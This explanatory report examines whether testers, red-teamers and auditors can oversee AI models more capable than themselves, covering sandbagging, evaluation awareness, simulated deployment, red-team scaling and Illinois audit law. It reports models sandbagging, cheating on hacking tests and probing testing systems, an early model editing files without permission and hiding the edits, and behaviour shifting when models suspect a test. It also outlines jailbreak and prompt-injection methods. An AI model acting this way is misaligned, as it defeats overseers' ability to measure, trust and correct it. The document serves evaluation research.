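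| Training on other tests | Show it correct answers to tests on which it isn't holding back | Ineffective |
| Anti-refusal training | Train it not to refuse requests | Ineffective |

The study had only one blue team and too few models to estimate a detection rate. Its tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to spot on open-ended work.

The blue team lost partly because it didn't know how the red team had trained the models and partly because it ran out of time, not because of a capability gap. The models were well behind the frontier of the time, and people had designed their disguises. Later analysis suggests that training Oak on the hacking challenges would have exposed it, but the blue team never tried this. A regulator with the developer's training records and more staff might well have won. Those records might be much less help if a model had worked out the disguise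 for itself.

### One correct example

The clearest result in the study was that training on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do should use the higher score either way. The researchers recommend that developers use this kind of training in the short term to remove any sandbagging.

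However, somebody has to supply the correct demonstration. The blue team took its examples from Claude Opus 4.1, which was stronger than the models the team was testing. If the model under test is the strongest available and the task is beyond human experts, there may be nobody who can write one. Easier examples of the same kind of task might be enough, but examples from other tests weren't. Testers could instead reward the model for successful attempts, which requires no demonstration, but there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

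The researchers also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of their own goals. Testers need permission to train the model, and the American order provides for "access" without specifying whether that includes training. A company could fix this with a sentence in a contract.

### Do models hold back on their own?

These results come from models that people had trained to hide their abilities. AISI had seen no spontaneous sandbagging by late 2025, which is somewhat reassuring. A model that began to sandbag would probably do it clumsily at first, and might discuss the plan in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. The researchers who ran the auditing game thought that models at the time might not get past even basic monitoring.

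But the lack of known cases is good evidence only if people have searched well for them. In the auditing game, capable auditors who knew some models might be sandbagging missed one of the two that were and accused every harmless model. So we have fairly good evidence against crude, frequent sandbagging but only weak evidence against rare or skilful sandbagging. That evidence is also a year old, and developers have released much more capable models since.

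### When the score is too high

Models also distort their scores upward by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on hacking tests from 2026 in which a model had to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The rules limited what it could attack. Every model AISI checked tried to break those rules at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the scoring software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI suspects that how developers train a model matters more than its ability.

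In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. This attempt was better evidence of danger than many successful runs would have been, but an overseer who saw only the scores would have missed it.

Cheating makes even a passed test less reliable as evidence, because success proves an ability only if the model did the task rather than finding the answer elsewhere. For a decision about whether to release a model, a score that is too high is less dangerous than one that is too low, but correcting for cheating can make the score too low. If testers count every attempt to cheat as a failure, a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly will look weaker than it is. Working out which results are valid takes time, and in the worst case cheating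 can invalidate a whole evaluation. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. In some cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Often they cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, which makes it less likely that a sandbagging model would reliably reveal itself in writing.

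For now, AISI has people read the transcripts, with help from an AI monitor that it tested on known examples of cheating. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. But it can rule out only cheating that the reviewers or the monitor can detect, and it expects that both may become less effective as models improve.

### How the tests wear out

The tests are likely to fail in stages as models improve, beginning when the tasks become too easy. Once a model solves every task in a set, its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability. The testers haven't shown that it is dangerous either, because the proxy tasks are simpler than the dangerous work they stand in for. They need harder tasks, and people who understand the subject well enough to create them. A maximum score is at least easy to see, and a cautious regulator can then assume that the model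 has the ability.

Grading is likely to break down later, and at different times in different fields. Hacking tests that use flags could remain gradable well beyond human skill if testers monitor well for cheating. A plan for making a dangerous virus has no flag to check, and no responsible tester would carry it out, so graders have to judge it by reading it. A grader who can't follow an excellent plan may mark it as a failure.

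In the last stage, nobody can detect the concealment, and the model would look only slightly weaker than its developers had expected. This could happen before the other stages, because a dishonest developer could train a model to hide its abilities today, as the red team did with models of modest ability.

A model that hides a dangerous ability without testers noticing might pose less risk of misuse than it seems. If testers with every advantage can't bring out the ability, most criminals probably can't either. But this holds only if the model treats testers and users alike, since a model that can tell them apart could fail the test and still help a criminal.

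## Do behaviour tests work on a model that recognises tests?

A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for behaviour tests than for capability tests. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, so a model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can write exploits, whether or not it recognised the test. A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to get a task finished. That result describes ordinary use only if the model would have done the same outside the test.

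Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a published account of how the company tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives an example. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. In a simulated pharmacy, Mythos 5 came across a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, which a machine was due to dispense that afternoon with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and decided to raise the alarm without stepping in itself. It might do the same in a real pharmacy, but the testers may have learned only what the model thought they wanted to see.

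Behaviour tests assume that the tester can build a situation the model does not recognise as a test. This gets harder as models get better at detecting small signs of artificiality.

### The Volkswagen precedent

In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published speed schedule. Its wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still. Volkswagen's software used cues like these to detect when a car was being tested. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesels on the road with measuring equipment on board and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the American limit. Both cars had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

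The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions in ordinary driving rather than with a subtler laboratory test. The cars were set to run clean when they detected a test, and this couldn't hide their emissions on the road, because a car that ran clean whenever it might be on the road would actually have had low emissions.

The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose. Investigators could look for a rule in the code and question the people who put it there. But a language model may learn in training both to recognise tests and to behave differently in them, without its developer intending or knowing about either.

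The cheating was also easier to detect in the cars. They polluted on every trip, so a few drives were enough, whereas a model's worst behaviour might appear only once in millions of conversations. The road measurements came years after the cars went on sale, and a model has no comparable real-world use to measure before its release.

### Spoken and unspoken suspicion

Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it gave to a limited group of users, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite. The model usually didn't mention this suspicion in its writing. Researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then found the suspicion with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions.

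The figure depends heavily on what is counted. Of individual conversation turns, 7.6% showed clear signs of awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. For comparison, the researchers applied the tool to 465 transcripts of real coding sessions inside the company. They found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%), and the model voiced it in none of them.

The model was especially likely to suspect a test when the scenario threatened it with shutdown, gave it great freedom in a high-stakes setting, or let it come across wrongdoing. These are the scenarios testers most need the model to believe, so the 29% average probably understates the problem where it matters. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on the others, which is somewhat reassuring.

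Cards for other Claude models show the same problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. Anthropic found significant levels of test awareness in Mythos 5 on several measures, but no dramatic increase over earlier models. It found that spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 was "significantly higher than in prior models". These results can't establish a trend because the cards don't all use the same tests and instruments.

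A model's suspicion that it is being tested has sometimes undermined the test. Anthropic put Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The company withheld the full results because the model had often said that it was in a test, and it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour, according to a passage from the model's card quoted by the programmer Willison (2025).

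Different measures of whether a test scenario is realistic enough give different results. Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos 5 by looking for a known pattern in its internal activity, by translating that activity into words, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The three measures were only weakly correlated. Scenarios built from real coding sessions looked about as natural as genuine sessions on the first measure but markedly less natural on the other two, so a tester who used only the first would have concluded that the scenarios were realistic enough.

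### Does suspicion change what a model does?

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families. Most could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.71 and people scored 0.82. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it bigger did.

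Much of this skill came from recognising exam-style formatting. When the researchers separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.62, and some of the stronger models did no better than guessing. They then compared six measures that could each pass for "evaluation awareness". Only one of the 15 pairs showed a significant correlation: models that were better at spotting tests were less easily swayed by the framing of a harmful request. A developer that reports one awareness score therefore leaves unclear which ability it measured. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what frontier models can detect.

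The same study shows that framing can raise or lower compliance with harmful requests. Across 35 models, the average compliance rate was 18%. It fell to about 13% when models were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to about 12% when they were assured that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. These results suggest that an artificial setting could also make a model look worse than it is, although Nayan and colleagues describe safety scores as optimistic.

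*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar confusion in models that control robots. Each task paired an innocent instruction with a hidden danger. In one, the model was told to make a buffer from two bottles that turned out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Alt put one or two routine jobs before the dangerous one because models that met the danger at once had often suspected a test. Even so, where the models' reasoning was visible, it showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single question-and-answer episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model controlled the robot step by step.

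DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The two other open models whose reasoning Alt could read in full also behaved more safely when suspicious. This fits the Volkswagen pattern of behaving better under test, but the setting could explain part of the gap, because the models were both more suspicious and much safer in the question-and-answer settings. Alt found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the bleach into the acid, and did so.

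Researchers can test more directly whether test awareness affects a model's behaviour by damping the internal signals linked to it. When Anthropic did this to an early version of Mythos Preview, misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. It still behaved better than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did without any damping. The results for Mythos 5 were harder to interpret because Anthropic got a clear effect from only one of three signals, and damping unrelated signals sometimes changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Suspecting a test probably makes these models behave somewhat better, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

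### Copying the road

Testers can copy a real situation instead of inventing a realistic one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, July 2026) describes how to do this with past user conversations.

The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counts the known kinds. The team uses the share of replies that show each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release. After release, the team checks the forecast by measuring real conversations in the same way.

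The method removed most of the signs of a test. The team used GPT-5.2 as the model under study and, in separate runs, to detect test awareness.

| Sign of awareness | Handcrafted tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about how overseers will judge it | 62–76% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

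In handcrafted alignment tests, the two kinds of reasoning appeared roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often as in real use. In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The model recognised the handcrafted tests mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of one kind changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds where the two methods could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each kind would stay as common as in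 the previous model.

The team's worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the real product. The team calculates that without those differences, its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. More engineering work can fix this problem without a smarter overseer.

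Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and send requests to other systems. If testers connect an unreleased agent to live systems, the test could cause the damage they are trying to predict. The team instead had a second model simulate the responses from the agent's tools, using the original session, a copy of the code and a library of past responses. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. With these three sources available to the simulator, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

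The judge was built on GPT-5.4, though, and the agent under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might detect a simulation that fooled the judge. For agents, checking whether the simulation is good enough therefore again depends on the assumption about the overseer's ability.

Only the developer has the conversations, so outsiders need another source of data. When the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. A regulator with the power to demand recent conversations, under suitable privacy rules, could close much of that gap.

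### When there is no traffic to copy

For everyday behaviour, simulated deployment largely avoids the assumption that the overseer is more capable than the model. If a model can't tell copied conversations from live ones, it has to treat them alike, so a model that behaved well whenever it might be in a test would also behave well in ordinary use.

Someone still has to recognise bad behaviour in the replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less openly. Copying real conversations makes the situation convincing, but it doesn't help graders judge answers that are too subtle for them.

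Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Testers can sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards, but only if the records contain such conversations. When a developer gives a model a new power, such as control of a company's payments, the old records contain no examples of its use.

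Anthropic ran into some of these limits with Mythos Preview. Before letting staff use the model as an agent, the company tested it for 24 hours, which included replaying a week of real prompts from its own coding agents. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then hid the evidence. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and made sure the edits wouldn't show up in the project's history.

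Anthropic doesn't blame this failure on the model recognising the tests. The worst behaviour was rare and arose in very long sessions, which are hard to simulate. The testing group was also small, and having only 24 hours encouraged it to look for blatant faults. More time and more varied sessions might have exposed the problem, so the failure was largely due to limited resources and coverage. As with Volkswagen, observing the product in use revealed what the tests had missed, but by then the company was already using the model internally.

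Test designers have the fewest real conversations to copy when the stakes are highest. Anthropic had a model rate how suspicious its test scenarios looked, and Mythos 5 suspected a test more in the scenarios rated more suspicious. One of the most suspicious told it to act as a purchasing assistant and then asked for weapons-grade nuclear material. The test would still be a fair guide if a model were just as suspicious of the same request made in earnest, but the model might be able to tell the difference. Anthropic can't tell which is true, because it has no reliable supply of real conversations with comparable stakes.

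Simulated deployment therefore removes the need to assume that the overseer is more capable than the model when testing common behaviour, at least in chat. Tests for the rare cases that most worry regulators still rely on that assumption, because someone has to invent a situation that the model will believe is real.

### The case for releasing anyway

Developers know this and still release their models. Anthropic considered the 29% figure for Mythos Preview low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in extreme cases. For Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that some of the most worrying scenarios, such as a model tampering with its own safeguards, would happen inside the company, where it has plenty of realistic data for building tests. It also noted that reducing the model's awareness of being tested had only a limited effect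 on its behaviour.

Anthropic's best argument is the track record. Earlier models had behaved in use broadly as the tests predicted, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that this would change dramatically between two models as similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. An overseer doesn't have to be more capable than a model to compare a forecast with what happened. But the argument depends on each model resembling the last, and it covers only situations that have already come up. The record is also imperfect, since Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were when it first used them, and calls the surprise "a concerning precedent".

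Anthropic has since become slightly less confident. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. By the time of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Claiming less

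Vishwarupe and colleagues propose keeping the tests as they are but changing what developers may conclude from them. They define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases after release. If other evidence suggests that testing lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 and the real rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

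An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently when tested. Over an equal mix of tests and ordinary use, a model that shows a behaviour in every test and never in use scores 50%, the same as a model that shows it half the time in both. An auditor therefore has to measure the two settings separately. A proposed audit called TRACE does this by repeating test tasks in a form that resembles ordinary use, then limiting the developer's claim to what the results support.

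| Developer's claim | What survives if tests and use diverge |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | The claim stands for the conditions of the test |
| The model does this 5% of the time | At best a rough range for real use |
| The model does this less than 10% of the time | Nothing about real use, if testing hides enough of the behaviour |
| Any claim, where nobody can estimate the difference | Undetermined until better evidence arrives |

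Vishwarupe and colleagues applied this to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made models more aware of their situation, and suppressing that awareness made covert behaviour rise again. In their view, OpenAI can say that the training works under test conditions, but it would need further evidence to claim a lasting reduction in real use.

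This discipline takes little effort, and less skill than disguising a test perfectly. An official who could never deceive a frontier model can still ask whether anyone measured how its behaviour differs between tests and real use, and can refuse a claim that the answer doesn't support. But estimating that difference requires a convincing imitation of real use, so TRACE depends on the same realism as simulated deployment. Where no one can build that imitation, TRACE's rules classify the claim as undetermined.

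Many claims about rare, high-stakes behaviour would be classed as "undetermined". A regulator would then have to decide whether to refuse the release, allow a small and closely monitored one, or let the developer go ahead. The proposal leaves that decision open, and a better test wouldn't settle how much unmeasured risk the public should accept.

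## Can red-teamers find flaws in a model more capable than they are?

If a red-teamer gets a model to misbehave, the flaw is real whether the red-teamer is an expert, an amateur or another model, and anyone can repeat the attack to confirm it. A failed attack shows much less, because a better attacker might have succeeded. So red-teaming relies on a capable overseer only when someone treats failed attacks as evidence of safety, as a developer does when it reports that a model withstood testing.

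Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a red team's failure to break a model suggests that the model is safe. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team falls behind and would break only 20% of unsafe models, and still 10% of safe ones, the odds fall by only about a tenth. A strong team's failure can also be weak evidence. If the team would break 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, its failure divides the odds by just 1.5.

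To interpret a failed attack, an overseer has to know how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur calls this test a positive control and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Kaur also warns that a hundred attempts by an expert who learns from each one should count as a single trial.

Red-teamers' skill matters little for common faults, which turn up without a clever attacker. By Kaur's formula, 520 harmless answers favour a fault rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor is only 1.3, so red-teamers have to search for such rare faults deliberately.

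Successful attacks are also limited as evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teamers usually stop as soon as harmful text appears. They have shown that the safeguards failed, but not that the text would help anyone do more damage than a web search would.

### Six hundred pairs of models

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured how attack success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. The researchers had 22 open models attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. Because models with safety training often refuse to attack, they first trained this behavior out of the attackers. Each attacker then used automated methods that imitate human red-teamers to try to make each target comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. A separate model judged the answers.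 The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law.

Attack success rose nearly linearly with the attacker's exam scores. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the capability gap between attacker and target changed. It declined gradually as targets approached the strongest attacker's level, then fell sharply once they surpassed it.

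The curve is easier to follow in odds. A model that scores 90% on the exam has odds of 9 to 1 of answering a question correctly. Written this way, the median curve is roughly:

odds of a successful attack = 2 × (attacker's odds ÷ target's odds)^1.5

Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam, which gives odds of about 8.8 to 1. The formula then predicts how often that person would get a target to comply with a harmful request.

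| Target's exam score | Target's odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 8.8 to 1 | 67% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 39% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 5% |

The red-teamer's skill is the same in every row. Under this forecast, human red-teaming loses most of its effectiveness as models become more capable than the red-teamers, and an overseer would learn less and less from a run of failed attacks.

The forecast is much less certain than the pattern behind it. The study involved no human attackers and used a knowledge exam as a proxy for skill at both attack and defence. The exam also stops at 100%, so it can't measure capability beyond that point. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the forecast. The curve explains about 80% of the variation in attack success against most of the Qwen2.5 targets, but only about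 30% against o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two were among the most capable targets, where a good fit matters most for the forecast. Still, the same general shape appeared when the researchers used a second set of harmful requests.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) comes closest, reporting automated attacks on those two models and Fable 5.1. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. Most attacks failed, but each target gave between 620 and 1,315 harmful answers, with no human expert involved. In one family of attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.7% to 9.5% across the three targets, although all three came from the same company. General ability probably doesn't explain a spread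 that wide. Testing the curve would require attackers of many different strengths.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. It took 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both figures are for biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else. The comparison somewhat overstates how much harder the second system was to break, because the first attack used a weakness that was already public, while the expert attacking the second system had to find a new one.

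The Institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In 2026 its researchers needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried against GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. In February the Institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

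If red-teamers are taking longer to find flaws, safeguards could be getting stronger, or the red-teamers could be getting weaker relative to the models. In the second case, the search times would keep rising even if the flaws remained, until the red-teamers found nothing and reported a clean result.

The best evidence for stronger safeguards comes from comparing different kinds of requests to the same model. The Institute's experts needed much longer to find a jailbreak for biological requests than for other kinds. A general capability gap can't explain that difference, because the model and the testers were the same. The Institute also compared models' exam scores with how well they resisted human attackers in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation, and the Institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its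 defences.

That doesn't refute Panfilov and colleagues. If the human attackers were still more capable than all the models, the paper's curve would predict only modest differences in success, from 98% against a target that scores 50% on the exam to 87% against one that scores 80%. The curve falls steeply only at higher target scores.

Human red-teamers can miss flaws that a stronger attacker finds in the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares human red-teamers with GPT-Red, a model trained to carry out prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material such as emails or web pages to hijack an AI agent that reads them. Against GPT-5.1, the humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Both attacked the same model, so most of the human failures reflected the limits of the attackers. Some of GPT-Red's advantage came from practice rather than greater ability,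 though. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack, and considerably better when it could try attacks on the target first.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the published trends can't show how much each contributes. OpenAI's later Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but a new model usually differs from the last in ability as well as training. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that two success rates are comparable only if they rest on the same kinds of attack and the same definition of success.

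A better experiment would vary one thing at a time. The same testers could attack one model with its outer safeguards on and then off, and attackers of different skill levels could attack the same protected model. Kaur's positive control, in which the developer plants a flaw in a model as capable as the new one, would help most. If the red team found the planted flaw, its failure to break the new model would be some evidence that the new model lacks similar flaws. If the team began to miss planted flaws, longer times to find flaws in new models would suggest that the testers were falling behind.

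### Setting a model to attack a model

If people are falling behind, overseers can use a strong model as the attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 to attack a varied group of defending models, as they describe in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, so each side's improvement made the other's training harder. The training used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage for a recent flagship model.

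The result was a much better attacker than GPT-5.5. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might not account for a model that training makes a stronger attacker than its exam score suggests. An overseer therefore doesn't have to match the target at everything, only at finding its flaws. In one trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

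Testing a model with human attacks alone can be misleading. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with attacks that people had written for an earlier competition, none worked, but GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. A developer relying on the human attacks would have reported a perfect score. However, people writing new attacks for GPT-5.6 might have done better, and the test left out the finished product's extra defences.

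But OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so a low success rate could mean the model has learned to resist this particular attacker. To check, the team excluded some of the strongest attacks and whole types of task from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these sets, and 89% in the best case, which is progress but well short of immunity. GPT-Red has also had less training on getting models to answer harmful requests, which is what the British figures measure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

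An AI used to attack a model needs less trust than one used to judge it, because anyone can rerun an attack that worked. Its failure to find flaws is harder to trust, because it might share the target's blind spots or deliberately hold back. This difficulty underlies the wider question of relying on AI evaluators.

For a government institute, a more immediate obstacle is getting access to such an attacker. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. It says it also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In September, it reported testing GPT-6 Astra with its newest internal attackers. Few regulators could match this on their own because they lack the money and access, but a law could give them supervised use of a developer's attacker.

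### Opening the model, or opening the contest

Access to a model's internals can also make up for a red-teamer's lack of ability. A program that can read the model's internal calculations can search for inputs that break it, so whoever runs the program doesn't have to outwit the model. Panfilov and colleagues note that such programs find strange but highly effective inputs that people often miss. Wallace and colleagues say that the searches often need a great many tries and that the attacks transfer poorly to new models. Even so, a failed search with full access is better evidence of safety than a failed attempt from outside, and a regulator can get that access by statute.

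Red-teamers may not need to outwit an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from the models they used as attackers, usually with about 1,500 harmful examples.

Companies can also offer bounties to anyone who breaks their safeguards, which helps because only one attacker has to succeed. If 20 people each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64%. Many of them will try the same ideas, so the real chance is lower. An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret because the company doesn't know how many capable people looked for a flaw. It could plant one in a test version and see whether anyone claims the reward.

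When the worry is misuse, red-teamers, like capability testers, only have to be as capable as the criminals, not the model. But criminals can use AI attackers too, so a system that took an expert seven hours to break at release may take much less time to break once a stronger open model is available. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out, even if the systems haven't changed.

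## What do independent audits check, and what must they take on trust?

Unlike red-teaming, an audit doesn't always involve running the model. For example, a developer might promise in its published safety framework to test every new model for skill at making biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit. An auditor of the developer's conduct would check whether it ran the test, recorded the score honestly and respected the limit, while an auditor of the model would check whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The developer could pass the conduct audit with a dangerous model if its test missed the danger, or fail with a harmless one because its staff skipped the test.

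Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law requires audits of companies, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as requiring audits of AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the duty "relatively modest", because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and doesn't judge what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate.

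### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The act's audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company published a safety framework and followed it, reported on each new model by the time of its release, sent summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in another section of the act.

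The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or failing to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for each later one.

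Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It gets access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, though the company can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The act doesn't specify whether those materials include the model itself.

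Illinois is the only one of the three states with such laws to require an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained a very similar requirement when it was introduced in March 2025, but the Senate removed it before the legislature passed the bill that year. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to amendments signed in March 2026, but the requirement was already gone by then. Cooley adds that California's law doesn't require audits either.

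New York's first draft would also have made companies write their safety rules in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. That clause disappeared too, and Illinois has no equivalent. The NYU center's example of what companies write instead is "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor, however capable, could find a company in breach of that promise. Trade groups opposed the Illinois audit requirement as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed standards. The NYU center replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop them. The capability gap causes neither the vague promises nor the lack of auditing standards and certified auditors.

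### Where the auditor's ability matters

For several of the Illinois duties, the table shows what an auditor can establish from records and interviews and what would require someone able to test the model.

| The company's duty | Records and interviews can show that | Only a capable tester could show that |
|---|---|---|
| Assess models against danger thresholds | It ran the tests it described | The tests would have found the ability |
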